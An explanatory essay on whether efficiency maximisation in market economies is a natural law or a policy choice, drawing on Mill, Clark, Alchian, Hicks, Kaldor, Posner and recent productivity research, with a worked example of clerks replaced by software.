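# Whether efficiency maximisation is a natural law or a policy choice in market economies

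## What the question means and the terms it needs

In a market economy, firms decide what to make, whom to employ and which machines to buy, taking account of prices and their rivals. People often defend such decisions by pointing to the market. A manager who replaces some staff with software may tell them that "the market demands it" and, when asked whether the dismissals were fair, answer that "the market allows it". Whether efficiency maximisation is a natural law or a policy choice is largely a question about what such remarks establish, and economists, philosophers and lawyers have argued over it since the nineteenth century.

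The two remarks fit together less well than they seem to. "Demands" is an excuse: the firm had no other course open to it. "Allows" is a permission, and a manager needs a permission only where there was something to decide. Four separate claims are in play:

1. Competition forces firms to be efficient.
2. Efficiency ought to be the default aim.
3. Whatever is lawful and profitable is morally permissible.
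4. The rules of the market are chosen and could differ.

None of these follows from the others. Suppose that the cheapest way to get rid of waste is to tip it into the river, and that no law forbids it. Competition may then push every factory to do so, but nobody would infer that factories ought to. Conversely, a monopolist feels little pressure to cut costs, but an economist can still think that it should. John Stuart Mill, the English philosopher and economist, made the general point in a passage of his *Logic* that Bladen quotes in *Mill on Political Economy* (1965). A scientific observer can show which means reach an end, but when the question is whether anyone ought to pursue that end, "science alone will never qualify him for the decision". Bladen complains that Mill himself often failed to notice how much his policy prescriptions depended on the ends he had picked.

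Whether a firm's conduct is permissible is also a separate question from whether efficiency is desirable. Someone who cares nothing for efficiency may hold that owners can run their firms wastefully because the firms are theirs. Someone else may want firms to be efficient and still think it wrong to mislead a customer, even when doing so is lawful and profitable.

A regularity can be real even if it holds only under rules that people chose. People most often treat compulsion and choice as rivals, as if man-made rules could not create real pressure. In chess, for example, people invented the rules and could have invented others, but under those rules a player with a king and queen can force checkmate on a lone king, whatever the opponent would prefer. The fact that a legislature chose a rule doesn't count against the rule either, since the legislature may have chosen it because it works well.

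Evidence about how much competition constrains firms matters to the moral argument, even if it cannot settle it, because it helps show who is to blame. If a firm's only alternative to dismissing staff really was closure, it is hard to blame the manager, and the complaint shifts to whoever set the rules under which closure was the alternative.

### Two senses of "natural law"

The phrase "natural law" has a descriptive sense and a moral one. In the descriptive sense, a natural law is a regularity that holds whatever people decide, as in physics. In the moral sense, it is a standard of right conduct that is supposed to bind people independently of legislation. A single well-documented exception counts against a descriptive law, so a firm that stays inefficient for decades and survives is evidence against the claim that competition compels efficiency in this strong sense. Violations do not count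 against a moral law, so the fact that theft is common is not an argument against property.

The moral sense of "natural law" enters economics mainly through property. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Markets* (2013) describes an argument, going back to John Locke, that people own themselves, come to own things by mixing their labour with them, and hold these rights before any state exists. If that is right, the state wrongs two people when it stops them from making a bargain, even if doing so makes everybody richer. Opponents answer that the state creates and protects property and the right to contract, so nobody can appeal to those rights as independent of politics. Debra Satz applies this view to markets generally in *What Do Markets Do?*, arguing that every market depends on background property rules and on legal and social institutions, so it is a mistake to use "state" and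 "market" as opposites.

A Lockean can accept most of what Satz describes. Courts and police can enforce a right to property without having created it, just as laws against assault did not make assault wrong. But a Lockean cannot easily get from a general right to own things to the detailed rules that govern a dismissal, such as the length of notice or the amount of severance pay. Those rules vary from country to country, and Locke's argument that people come to own land by mixing their labour with it does not settle them. Some writers have conflated the two senses of natural law. The American economist John Bates Clark, for example, thought that a natural law governed wages and that its results were also just.

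### What Mill thought was fixed and what he thought was chosen

Mill's *The Principles of Political Economy* (1848) contains the best-known attempt to separate natural laws from human choices in economics. Mill held that the laws of production "partake of the character of physical truths". Doubling the labour on a piece of land will not double the food it yields unless somebody improves the method of cultivation, and people's opinions cannot change this. The distribution of wealth, by contrast, "is a matter of human institution solely", because once goods exist, people can give them to whomever they like on whatever terms they like. Mill argued that people keep even what they make alone and unaided only by society's permission, because others would take it if society did not stop them.

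He added that although society may subject distribution to any rule it thinks best, the consequences of that rule are "as little arbitrary" as the laws of production, and people have to discover them by observation and reasoning. A parliament can set a minimum wage at any level, for example, but it cannot also set the number of people employers will then want to hire.

Mill returned to the distinction in a passage of his *Autobiography* that W. J. Ashley quotes in his introduction to Mill's *Principles of Political Economy with some of their Applications to Social Philosophy*. Mill credits his wife, Harriet Taylor, with making the distinction a living principle of the *Principles*. He agrees that "given certain institutions and customs" certain causes determine wages, profits and rent. But he says most economists "drop the indispensable presupposition" and conclude that these causes must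 fix everyone's share by a necessity that no human effort can alter. As in the chess example, Mill accepts the regularities but denies that they hold without the rules.

Economists tend to presuppose competition. In his chapter on competition and custom, Mill observes that custom fixed rents until quite recently and that even in his own day one market often had two prices for the same thing. He thought economists exaggerate the effect of competition because only competition lets them state general laws, and that they write as though it actually did whatever it tends to do. In the *Logic* he had claimed that competition was as intense as they assumed only in Great Britain and the United States, and that a shopkeeper elsewhere might well care more for ease or vanity than for money. He did not estimate how far real markets fall short of the competition economists assume, as Ashley points out,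 and he told readers to make the correction themselves.

The economist Friedrich Hayek later charged that Mill had separated production from distribution, as if a society could divide its product however it liked without affecting how much it produced. The Fraser Institute's *Production and Distribution*, a chapter on Mill, rejects the charge, and its reading of Mill seems right. Mill blamed low output in Ireland on arrangements that denied Irish labourers the fruits of their work, which makes sense only if distribution affects production. But his wording invited the charge, because he wrote of what people can do with "the things once there". That phrase covers this year's harvest but not next year's, which depends on how much people sow and therefore on what they expect to keep. The line between what is fixed and what is chosen is thus clear for goods that already exist but blurred for goods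 that people have yet to make.

Accepting the distinction also does not commit anyone to reform, because one can believe that the rules are chosen and still treat the results as fixed in practice. Mill called the economics he had inherited from David Ricardo "provisional", but Ashley notes that he meant it would hold for as long as private property lasted, and he saw no need to revise its main conclusions in the meantime.

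### Three meanings of efficiency

"Efficiency" has at least three meanings in these arguments, and one example can illustrate them all. A firm employs 40 clerks at $50,000 a year each, or $2.0m in total. It replaces them with software that does the same work for $0.4m a year, saving $1.6m a year. The clerks all find other jobs, but at $30,000 a year, so each loses $20,000 a year and together they lose $0.8m.

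Managers usually use "efficiency" to mean productive efficiency, which is making a given output at the lowest cost. The firm has improved on this measure because it does the same work for $1.6m less. Blaug (2007), in *The Fundamental Theorems of Modern Welfare Economics, Historically Contemplated*, describes a related concept, static efficiency, as getting the most output from given inputs, and warns against confusing it with growth over time. A patent, for example, is statically inefficient because it is a temporary monopoly, but governments accept it because it helps to spread new knowledge.

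Productive efficiency is partly a technical matter. How many documents the software can process in an hour is a physical truth in Mill's sense. But "lowest cost" also depends on prices, including the clerks' wage. If the clerks had earned less than $10,000 each, the software would have been the more expensive option. *Welfare Economics* (1987), in The New Palgrave Dictionary of Economics, makes the same point about a whole economy, where the value of a production plan depends on the prices used to measure it, and those prices depend on who owns what. So even the narrowest sense of efficiency depends partly on what Mill called human institution.

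The other two meanings cover everyone a change affects. A Pareto improvement, named after the Italian economist Vilfredo Pareto, makes at least one person better off and nobody worse off, and a state is Pareto efficient when no such change is possible. The idea is attractive because it avoids weighing one person's satisfaction against another's. Hicks (1939), in *The Foundations of Welfare Economics*, compared that weighing to taking a temperature with many thermometers that all work on different principles. But Hicks also observed that an indefinite number of states are Pareto efficient and that they differ in how they distribute wealth. The criterion gives no way to choose among them. Satz quotes the economist Amartya Sen's remark that a state can be Pareto efficient with some people in misery and others in luxury, provided that nobody can help the miserable without taking from the rich.

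Replacing the clerks is not a Pareto improvement, since 40 people end up worse off. Hardly any change would be. Hicks pointed out that under private enterprise any ordinary change of economic policy alters prices, which hurts some buyers or sellers. He and Nicholas Kaldor therefore proposed a weaker test, also in 1939. A Kaldor-Hicks improvement is a change whose winners gain enough to compensate the losers in full, whether or not they do so. Replacing the clerks passes this test because the firm gains $1.6m and the clerks lose $0.8m, a net gain of $0.8m.

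| Per year | Firm | 40 clerks | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| No compensation | +$1.6m | −$0.8m | +$0.8m |
| Firm pays each clerk $20,000 | +$0.8m | $0 | +$0.8m |

Only the second row is a Pareto improvement. Both rows have the same total, so an economist who looks only at totals will see no difference between them.

If wages are a fair measure of what people produce, the $0.8m is a real gain to society. The firm's output has not changed, the clerks now do $1.2m worth of work elsewhere (40 times $30,000), and the software uses up $0.4m of resources. If the clerks find no work at all, they lose $2.0m and the change fails the Kaldor-Hicks test by $0.4m, leaving aside any value they put on their free time. The firm saves $1.6m in both cases, so its accounts are the same whether society gains or loses. In a related setting, Hicks wrote that before recommending that redundant firms close, economists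 ought to be very sure that the discarded workers and equipment will move to more productive uses.

Neither man thought the test settled who should bear the loss. Kaldor's example was the 1846 repeal of the Corn Laws, the English tariffs on grain. The repeal helped people who bought bread and hurt landlords. *Kaldor-Hicks compensation*, in The New Palgrave Dictionary of Economics and the Law, quotes his view that whether to compensate the landlords "is a political question". Hicks likewise called it a question of distribution, on which no generally acceptable principle exists. But he was uneasy that reformers had usually pushed their measures through without compensation, so that economic progress had, he wrote, "accumulated a roll of victims". He wanted economists to habitually consider every reform together with some scheme of compensation, and to count any output lost because of the scheme.

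In a footnote to the same paper, Hicks considers the hard-boiled reply that losers deserve nothing because they should have allowed for the risk. He thought this was "probably a decisive consideration" for inventions, but added that if people always treated it as decisive, the case for actively pursuing efficiency in other ways would suffer. It is not obvious why inventions should be special. A clerk who trained ten years ago could hardly have allowed for this year's software, and Hicks does not explain how one might have done so. Critics also object to the Kaldor-Hicks test on other grounds, including that it can rank each of two situations above the other.

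### The two welfare theorems

People who argue that markets are efficient often have in mind the first theorem of welfare economics, which is that every competitive equilibrium is Pareto efficient. In a competitive equilibrium, prices are such that supply equals demand for every good, each person does as well as possible within their budget, and each firm earns the largest profit it can. The theorem needs strong assumptions. Everyone must be a price taker, too small to influence any price. There must be no public goods, such as national defence, and no externalities, which are costs or benefits that fall on people not party to a decision. Everyone must have equal access to information.

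For an economy of firms alone, the proof is short enough to give. Let p be the list of prices, all of them positive, and let Y be the total net output of all firms in equilibrium, with inputs counted as negative. Suppose that some other feasible plan, Z, gave more of at least one good and no less of any other. At the going prices Z would then be worth more than Y:

p · Z > p · Y

Each side of this inequality is the combined profit of all firms, so at least one firm must earn more under Z than under Y. But in equilibrium every firm already earns as much as it can at those prices, so no such Z exists.

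The proof assumes that firms maximise profit and shows that their separate decisions, added together, waste nothing. Because it assumes this behaviour, it cannot show that competition forces firms to adopt it, and anyone who claims that competition does so needs another argument or some evidence. The result also depends on who owned what at the outset. The assumptions often fail, for example when a factory's smoke damages its neighbours or when an employer has monopsony power, meaning it can cut pay without losing its whole workforce.

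Sources disagree about how much of the theorem applies to real markets. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy says the strict conditions never hold in practice, but that the model's argument that prices convey information about what people want without a central planner still applies. Blaug is more critical of the theorem's standing, and particularly of its supposed origins. Textbooks present it as a proof of Adam Smith's "invisible hand", and The New Palgrave Dictionary of Economics traces its philosophy back to Smith. Blaug calls this attribution a historical travesty. Smith used "competition" to mean a process of rivalry, not a market full of price takers, and he praised commercial society because it grew. Blaug dates the theorem to Pareto in 1906 and says the concept of efficiency never appears in *The Wealth of Nations*.

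Conversely, under the second theorem, almost any Pareto-efficient state can arise as a competitive equilibrium if the government first sets the right lump-sum taxes and transfers. Besides price-taking, this requires convexity, which for production means roughly that there are no economies of scale and that any mixture of two workable production plans is also workable. If the theorem applied to real economies, a society could leave production to competition and choose its distribution separately. This is a modern version of Mill's distinction, and it has the same weakness. A transfer is lump-sum only if nobody can change its size by behaving differently, and hardly any real tax or benefit meets that condition.

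Compensation for the clerks is not like that either, because the firm owes it only if it dismisses them. If the law lets the firm dismiss them without compensation, the firm buys the software and keeps $1.6m a year. If the law makes it pay them $0.8m a year, it still buys the software and keeps $0.8m. For these 40 jobs, a required payment below $1.6m affects only who gets the gain, though a firm that expects to owe compensation may be more reluctant to hire clerks in the first place. If the required payment is above $1.6m, the firm keeps its clerks and there is no gain. The legislature can choose any of these three rules, but it can't choose how the firm will respond.

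## The case that competition compels efficiency

Economists have defended general versions of the manager's claim that "the market demands it". Clark argued that competition leaves employers with no surplus to be generous with. Half a century later, Armen Alchian argued that it hardly matters whether managers want to be efficient, because unprofitable firms disappear regardless.

### Why employers bid wages up to the marginal product

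Clark (1899), in *The Distribution of Wealth*, set out to show that the distribution of income "is controlled by a natural law", which without friction would give labour and capital exactly what each creates. For labour, the relevant quantity is the marginal product, the extra output an employer gets from one more worker. Clark imagines a profitable mill that employs a thousand men and could take on twenty more without new machinery, so any extra output would be due to the new workers.

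The table gives invented figures for such a mill. Each extra worker adds slightly less output than the one before, because all the workers share the same machines.

| Workers in the mill | Last worker adds, per day | Owner's gain on that worker at a wage of $1.50 | At $2.00 | At $2.20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 980 | $2.20 | +$0.70 | +$0.20 | $0 |
| 1,000 | $2.00 | +$0.50 | $0 | −$0.20 |
| 1,020 | $1.80 | +$0.30 | −$0.20 | −$0.40 |
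| 1,050 | $1.50 | $0 | −$0.50 | −$0.70 |

Suppose a district has many mills like this one and 1,000 workers for each mill. At $1.50 a day every owner would like 1,050 workers, so an owner can expand only by hiring men away from another mill. One who offers $1.60 still makes nearly 40 cents a day on the first man he attracts. The other owners have to match the offer or lose their men, and the bidding continues until the wage reaches $2.00, when no owner wants more than 1,000 workers. In Clark's words, the competition between employers "stops only when this profit is annihilated". At $2.20 the owners would want only 980 workers each, and the men left without work would offer to work for less.

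Some workers do jobs that the mill can't do without, but Clark argues that they can't hold out for more than the last man hired gets, because workers of the same ability are interchangeable. If one of them leaves, the owner gives his job to whoever was doing the least necessary work, and loses only that work. Workers also move between trades. If the last man hired adds $1.50 a day to output in one trade and $2 in another, employers in the second trade gain by hiring from the first until the difference disappears.

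Clark applied the same reasoning to the prices of goods. In his model, firms undercut one another until prices cover only wages, including pay for management, and interest on capital. Competition then compels efficiency because an owner who pays a worker $2.00 a day to add $1.80 of value has no profit to cover the 20-cent loss.

Clark heavily qualified his law. By "natural" he meant "static", meaning the rates that would emerge if the economy stopped changing. *A Certain Rude Honesty* (Leonard, 2003) lists what the model holds constant (population, capital, technology, the organisation of firms and consumer demand) and what it assumes, including full employment and perfect mobility of labour and capital. Clark compared natural rates to the level around which a stormy ocean rises and falls. He said that perfect competition exists "nowhere", and that a price fixed by a government or a monopolist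 is not a natural one. His law therefore describes what happens under competition, and whether it holds depends on what people decide.

He accepted that employers could sometimes act out of kindness. An employer neither gains nor loses by hiring a clerk who adds exactly what he costs, so "humanity or other motives will determine your action". Once the clerk is hired, inertia leads the employer to tolerate a small loss before dismissing him. But this leeway is too small for any employer to keep 40 redundant clerks.

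### Selection without intention

Alchian (1950), in *Uncertainty, Evolution, and Economic Theory*, argued that economists can do without Clark's assumption that employers know what each worker adds, since real managers often don't. When the future is uncertain, every decision has a range of possible outcomes, and a manager trying to maximise profit still has to choose between a higher average profit with more risk and a lower average with less. But profitable firms survive and loss-making firms disappear, whatever their managers intended.

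Alchian illustrates this with thousands of travellers who leave Chicago on roads picked at random, only one of which has petrol stations. Before long the only travellers still moving are on that road, although none of them chose it for the petrol. He applies the same reasoning to a rise in wages. Even if every businessman in a survey says that he does not adjust his workforce in response, firms that happen to use less labour relative to capital now have lower costs than their rivals and are more likely to survive. The average firm ends up using less labour even if no firm has changed its methods.

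In 1953 Milton Friedman used a similar argument to defend modelling firms as if they maximised expected returns. He argued that a business whose habits happen to bring high returns gains the resources to expand, while one with worse habits loses resources and can survive only with outside money.

This is a better excuse for layoffs than Clark's theory because it doesn't depend on an ideal market. If keeping redundant staff puts a firm's costs far enough above its rivals', the firm eventually fails, and the staff lose their jobs anyway, along with all their colleagues.

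But Alchian claimed less than people often assume. To survive, a firm needs positive profits, not the largest possible profits, and it has to outperform only its actual competitors. The prize in a race goes to the fastest runner "even if all the competitors loaf". Selection also works only on what firms happen to try, so a firm won't fail for keeping its clerks if no firm in its industry has tried the software. Alchian thought an economist who expects firms to converge on the best possible action "may be pushing his luck too far".

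He also did not think that a firm's long life proves it is well run. He borrowed an example from the mathematician Émile Borel, in which two million Parisians pair off and toss coins, and each pair stops when the players are level again. At one toss a second for eight hours a day, about a hundred pairs would still be playing after ten years.

In Alchian's story, moving the petrol stations to another road changes which travellers keep going. Governments can similarly change which firms survive, because the conditions for survival include taxes, wage rates and laws. A firm that alone gives its dismissed clerks a year's pay may fall behind its rivals. If the law requires every firm to do so, none falls behind, except perhaps to foreign competitors that escape the rule. So each firm may have been unable to act differently even though all of them together could have.

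### Atkinson's defence of layoffs at profitable firms

Robert Atkinson's *We Don't Want Our Companies to Be Jobs Programs* applies the argument from competition to current layoffs. It was published in February 2026 by the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), an American think tank that favours faster innovation, in response to press reports that criticised profitable companies for cutting staff. Atkinson argues that a company that can produce the same output with 5% fewer workers should not keep the surplus workers. In his account, the company's profits rise at first, but then its competitors make the same savings, and competition forces them all to pass most of the money on to customers. He writes that preventing this would require rewriting "the fundamental laws of economics".

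His evidence is that American output per hour has risen by about 299% since 1950, while average profit margins have shown no long-run upward trend. He also imagines a socialist economy of worker-owned cooperatives in which AI lets each cooperative produce the same output with 10% fewer people. If all the members refused to leave, he argues, incomes would stagnate and prices would not fall. He does want the government to do much more for people who lose their jobs through no fault of their own.

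In the earlier example, replacing 40 clerks with software saves a firm $1.6m a year. The pressure on the firm to do this depends on its rivals. While they still employ clerks, a firm that keeps its own forgoes the saving but is no worse off than before. Once they have bought the software and cut their prices by the full saving, the firm has to match those prices, and its revenue falls by $1.6m a year for the same work.

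| Annual profit of a firm that keeps its clerks | Before rivals buy the software | After rivals buy it and cut prices |
|---|---|---|
| Highly profitable firm | $3.0m | $1.4m |
| Less profitable firm | $1.0m | −$0.6m |

The less profitable firm must follow its rivals or close, but the highly profitable one can keep its clerks and stay in business. Competition also does not force the first firm in the industry to buy the software, unless it has good reason to think a rival is about to. By Atkinson's own account, the first firm buys it because it will earn more. The argument from necessity is therefore weakest for the layoffs he set out to defend, those at profitable companies.

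Much of Atkinson's article is about whether layoffs are desirable. He writes that "we should want" companies to shed workers they no longer need, and his example of cooperatives would be pointless if their members could not refuse to do so. His remarks on *The Washington Post*, which announced steep layoffs that month, are also about desirability. Critics pointed out that $100m would reduce the fortune of its owner, Jeff Bezos, only from $248.7 billion to $248.6 billion. Atkinson replies by asking why anyone should subsidise a paper that loses that much in a year. That is a fair question, but in asking it he concedes that Bezos could subsidise the paper. Bezos is therefore a source of the outside money that Friedman said can keep a failing business alive.

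The evidence on profit margins also supports less than it seems to. If profits stay at 8% of sales while real sales per hour of work quadruple, real profit per hour quadruples too, so owners keep the same share of a much larger total. That fits Atkinson's claim that most of the gain goes elsewhere, but it does not show whether the dismissed workers got any of it.

Economists also dispute whether margins have been flat. Jan De Loecker, Jan Eeckhout and Gabriel Unger estimated in 2020 that the average markup of listed American firms rose from 21% above marginal cost in 1980 to 61% in 2016, and that their average profit rate rose from 1% to 8%. James Traina objected that most of the rise in markups disappears if one counts marketing and management among the costs that vary with output. Even on the higher estimate, the median markup hardly changed, and the increase came from the firms with the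 highest markups. If that is right, the typical firm faces about as much competitive pressure as it did in 1980, while the most profitable firms face much less.

### Whether a market wage is a deserved wage

Clark wanted his theory to justify wages as well as explain them. He wrote that the economy, where nothing obstructs it, "assigns to every one what he has specifically produced". He asked whether a rule that gives people their product is just in the highest sense, but Fiorito and Vatiero, in *On John Bates Clark’s “Naive Productivity Ethics.” A Note*, point to his many remarks on the system's honesty and beneficence as signs that he thought it was. They also show that economists of nearly every school rejected this part of his work, including some who admired the rest. Henry Seager, who said Clark's book marked an epoch in American economics, told students that labour, land and capital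 might each get the equivalent of what they produce and that this could still be "a very unfair division".

Thomas Nixon Carver, a former student of Clark's, objected that Clark's theory deals with what goes to land, labour and capital, while justice concerns what goes to people. Most of the other critics repeated this objection. Even if a field adds $500 to the value of a harvest, it does not follow that the man who inherited the field should have the $500. Carver pointed out that a follower of Henry George could accept Clark's theory and still want the state to take the rent of land, and a socialist could accept it and still want the state to own the machines.

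This is decisive against Clark's defence of income from property, but less effective against his defence of wages, because a worker can't inherit someone else's labour. Other critics challenged the defence of wages directly. Herbert Davenport observed that a worker is productive, in the sense that matters to an employer, if he brings in money, whether by doing useful work, adulterating goods or drawing up false affidavits. Allyn Young added that what people can produce often depends on the opportunities they have had, which society largely controls.

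Walter Adriance doubted whether one worker's product exists at all when labour and capital produce something together. Clark had recognised this difficulty in his example of a man who fishes from a dugout canoe and cannot divide his catch between his own effort and the canoe, since both contributed to every fish. Clark thought a labour market solves the problem by revealing how much an employer loses when one worker leaves. His son, John Maurice Clark, defended this method, arguing that the worker's absence surely causes the loss. That seems right about causes, but it is an awkward basis for deciding what workers deserve. If it takes two people to lift a crate and an employer pays $10 for the job, the loss is $10 whichever of them leaves, and they can't both deserve $10.

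Another of Young's objections bears directly on whether wages follow a natural law. He imagined a statute that raised wages by half. Unemployment would increase, but wages would still tend to equal the marginal product, because employers would cut their workforces until the two matched. In the mill, if the statute sets the wage at $2.20, the owner employs 980 workers, and the last of them adds exactly $2.20. So a wage that equals the marginal product is not thereby shown to be the right wage, because many other wages would also equal it under other laws.

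John Maurice Clark ended up defending a much weaker position, writing in 1914 that income would measure what people deserve under fair competition and "a perfectly just distribution of property, education and opportunity". Adriance replied that this fell far short of the original claim. He was right, because no existing wage meets those conditions.

In a 1913 article for the *Atlantic Monthly*, the elder Clark accepted that a legal minimum wage might be justified where workers earn less than their marginal product, provided that the minimum is no higher than that product. Such underpayment can last where employers have monopsony power. He called any higher minimum risky at best, and "inhumane" if the state failed to support the people who lost their jobs as a result. He expected a minimum of about ten dollars a week to hit the affected businesses like a tornado. Robert Prasch cites the article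 to present Clark as a progressive. Leonard disagrees, noting that Clark spends nine pages warning of unemployment and two paragraphs on the exception. Leonard's reading is better, but the exception matters because Clark's own theory implies that the state may correct a wage when competition fails to.

Seager and other progressive reformers agreed with Clark that a high minimum wage would put the least productive workers out of work, but they saw this as an advantage. They wanted to remove people they called "unemployable" from the labour market, in some cases to labour colonies. Clark disagreed with them about whose interests counted, and regarded the same job losses as the main reason to oppose the law.

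### How much room firms have in practice

Firms that make the same thing in the same country differ considerably in productivity, which they would not if competition strictly compelled efficiency. Syverson's *What Determines Productivity?* (2010) surveys research on total factor productivity, the output a producer gets from a given combination of labour, capital and materials. Syverson found that within narrowly defined American manufacturing industries, such as saw-blade manufacturing, a plant at the 90th percentile makes on average 1.92 times as much as a plant at the 10th percentile from the same measured inputs. Syverson's *The Sources and Consequences of Productivity Differences* (2012) reports that these gaps persist, so the less productive plants are not all about to close.

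Suppose a plant at the 10th percentile of productivity just breaks even selling its blades at $100 a box. A plant at the 90th percentile that sells the same blades and pays the same input prices can make a box for about $52. Its owner could keep many redundant clerks before the business was in danger.

Some of the gap may come from how economists measure it. Many data sets record a plant's revenue but not how many blades it sold, so a plant that merely charges more looks more productive. Worker skill and machine quality are also hard to observe. Chang-Tai Hsieh and Peter Klenow faced similar problems in 2009, when they compared how much an extra unit of labour or capital brings in at different firms. Clark had predicted that workers would move until these amounts were equal. Hsieh and Klenow found large differences, and calculated that manufacturing productivity would rise by 30–50% in China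 and 40–60% in India if those countries allocated labour and capital as well as the United States does.

Such calculations are sensitive to errors in the data. *Plant-to-Table(s and Figures)* (Rotemberg and White, 2021) compares what American plants report to the census with the edited data most researchers use. Measured efficiency of allocation was about 5 times higher in the edited data in 2002 and 2007, and 50 times higher in 2012, even after extreme values were trimmed. The raw reports surely contain mistakes, but editing can also remove real differences, so it's safer to conclude that large gaps exist than to rely on any particular estimate of the resulting losses.

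*What Drives Differences in Management?* (Brynjolfsson, Foster and colleagues, 2017) reports a survey of 32,000 American manufacturing plants. Differences in management practices accounted for about a fifth of the spread in productivity, roughly as much as research and development and twice as much as information technology. Competition was one of four factors linked to better management, which supports the view that competition disciplines firms. But 40% of the variation in management was between plants belonging to the same firm, so a company can evidently run one plant well and another badly for some time without going bankrupt.

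A survey cannot rule out that productive plants find it easier to adopt good practices. Nicholas Bloom and colleagues therefore ran an experiment, published in 2013 as *Does Management Matter?*, on 20 plants in 17 large textile firms near Mumbai. Consultants spent a month diagnosing problems at every plant. At 14 randomly chosen plants, they then spent four more months helping managers introduce routine practices such as regular maintenance, quality records and stock control. Productivity at these plants rose by 17% in the first year relative to the other six, and within three years the firms that received the help had opened more plants. The sample was small, but the random assignment makes it hard to attribute the gain to anything except the consulting.

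The owners had mostly not known about these practices or had not believed that they would be profitable. A defender of the compulsion view could therefore object that the experiment does not show managers choosing to be inefficient. But by Alchian's argument, motives make no difference to survival. If a firm can survive with 17% lower productivity because of ignorance, it could also survive the same loss caused by kindness. Bloom and colleagues concluded that competition had not driven out the badly managed firms, partly because well-managed rivals lacked the managerial time to expand.

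Defenders of the selection argument can reply that selection does work, though slowly, and they have good evidence. Lucia Foster, John Haltiwanger and C. J. Krizan studied American retailing in the 1990s and found that virtually all the growth in labour productivity came from more productive new shops replacing much less productive ones that closed. Alchian's theory predicts this pattern, in which average productivity rises although most individual shops do not improve. Investors can also speed up the process by replacing the managers of a firm that is nowhere near closing, though that pressure comes from owners who want higher returns, not from customers or rivals.

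Competition may remove a wasteful shop over ten years, but that is a weak justification for a particular dismissal, because a manager deciding this year whether to retrain 40 clerks or dismiss them can often afford either. Competition also does not select for efficiency alone. Foster, Haltiwanger and Syverson studied industries in which they could separate prices from physical output, and found that demand for a plant's products affected its survival even more than its technical efficiency did. A firm whose products are in demand can bear costs that would put a less popular rival out of business.

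## The case for efficiency as the default aim of policy

If competition leaves many firms with some choice about how efficient to be, anyone who thinks they should be efficient has to explain why. Several lawyers and economists accept that a society could build its laws around another aim, but argue that it would do worse. They mostly address judges and legislators, who may have to decide, for example, whether the law should let a firm replace 40 clerks with software or protect the clerks even if that reduces efficiency.

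Replacing the clerks passes the Kaldor-Hicks test even if nobody compensates them. One response to this problem is that their wages already included compensation for the risk of being replaced. Others argue that later improvements will compensate them, or that the tax system should. The burden-of-proof argument mostly does not address compensation.

### Consent in advance

Richard Posner, an American law professor who later became a federal judge, proposed wealth maximisation, the principle that law should allocate resources to those willing and able to pay the most for them. *Reducing Inequality on the Cheap* (Liscow, 2014) describes wealth in this sense as the sum of what people would pay for everything an economy produces, including side effects such as pollution. Ability to pay matters as much as willingness, as Posner's own example shows. A poor family needs a scarce growth hormone to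 prevent a child's dwarfism, and a rich family wants it to make a child of normal height a few inches taller. If the rich family would pay more, wealth is greater when that family gets the hormone. The philosopher Ronald Dworkin denied that wealth defined this way is a value at all.

Posner (1980), in *The Ethical and Political Basis of the Efficiency Norm*, based his defence of efficiency on consent. Someone who buys a lottery ticket and loses has consented to the loss, provided there was no fraud or duress. Posner thought much of business life is similar. The normal return on starting a business includes a premium for the risk that a rival will develop something better. And if a company moves its plant and land prices fall in the town it leaves, the landowners there have already been compensated, because the chance of a move lowered the price they paid.

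Often people have not agreed to any rule, so Posner asks what they would have agreed to beforehand. Suppose one rule makes drivers pay for every injury they cause, and another makes them pay only if they were careless. If the second rule costs less overall, drivers would choose it in advance and insure themselves against injuries by careful drivers, even though some will later be hurt and receive no damages.

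This argument applies to the clerks only if their wages included a premium for the risk of losing their jobs. Suppose a clerk has a 2% chance of dismissal each year, and dismissal would cost $20,000 a year for ten years, or $200,000. A fair premium is then $4,000 a year. If clerks believe the risk is only 0.5%, they will settle for $1,000, which is far too little for the risk they actually face. The argument is weak when hardly anyone foresaw the technology, as is the hard-boiled reply that Hicks considered.

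What people would have agreed to can also count against the employer. Most people dislike large risks, so many clerks would accept a somewhat lower salary in return for generous severance pay. Drivers can buy accident insurance separately, but insurance against a lasting fall in pay is hard to buy. The clerks might therefore have chosen a severance law, even if it reduced efficiency somewhat.

Posner proposed wealth maximisation as a rule for judges in common-law cases, who would apply it without considering whether the parties were rich or poor. His argument that people would consent to this rule is convincing where anybody might end up on either side of a dispute, as with drivers, but much less so where one group can expect to lose repeatedly. The argument therefore supports wealth maximisation only as a presumption, and only in some areas of law.

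### Hicks's long run

In 1941 Hicks gave a different reason for pursuing efficiency. If the members of a community consistently organise it around efficiency, he wrote, then after enough time there is a "strong probability that almost all of them would be better off" than under some other principle (quoted in Xu and Yoshihara, 2025, *Does dynamic market competition with technological innovation leave no one behind?*). He called this the creed of classical economics. Max Corden later named it "Hicksian optimism" and made the stronger claim that eventually everyone would probably be better off. DeMartino (2015), in *Harming Irreparably*, rejects the argument but considers it the best existing defence of the Kaldor-Hicks test.

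One argument for efficiency as the default aim is that each person's gains and losses average out over many reforms. Suppose one reform a year permanently adds $300 to the annual income of a random half of the population and takes $100 from the other half. After one reform, half the population is worse off than at the start. After ten, about 5% are, and after twenty, fewer than 1% are, even without any compensation for the losers.

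This argument depends on each reform's losers being drawn at random. If the same half lose every time, they are $2,000 a year poorer after twenty reforms, even though every reform passed the Kaldor-Hicks test. Losses from new technology may well fall repeatedly on the same people. Clerks who lose their jobs to software are likely to move into other office work, which the next version may also be able to do.

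The averaging also takes time. An Econlib (2009) post mocks the claim that everyone gains by citing an elderly, childless misanthrope, who will probably die before the long-run gains arrive. A clerk whose pay drops from $50,000 to $30,000 may be in a similar position. If real pay then grows by 2% a year, it takes about 26 years to return to $50,000, so a clerk whose pay was cut at 55 would be 81.

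Hicks's defenders can answer that the clerk would never have earned $50,000 without earlier innovations that put other people out of work. They would compare outcomes over a whole life, including childhood, and by that measure most people in rich countries probably are better off. This is a good reason not to obstruct improvements, but it doesn't justify refusing compensation, since most of the long-run gains would still arrive if the winners paid the losers along the way.

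Xu and Yoshihara tested Hicks's optimism in a simple mathematical model. Each generation is one person, who works when young and lives on savings when old. Technology improves for a time and the economy then settles down. They proved that no efficient and individually rational method of allocating goods can guarantee that every later generation will eventually be better off than the first. Individually rational roughly means that nobody does worse by taking part than by going it alone. Competitive markets meet both conditions, so the result refutes the claim that everyone must gain from them in the end. But Hicks claimed only a strong probability that almost everyone would gain, and a model in which people differ only in when they are born can't be used to estimate that probability.

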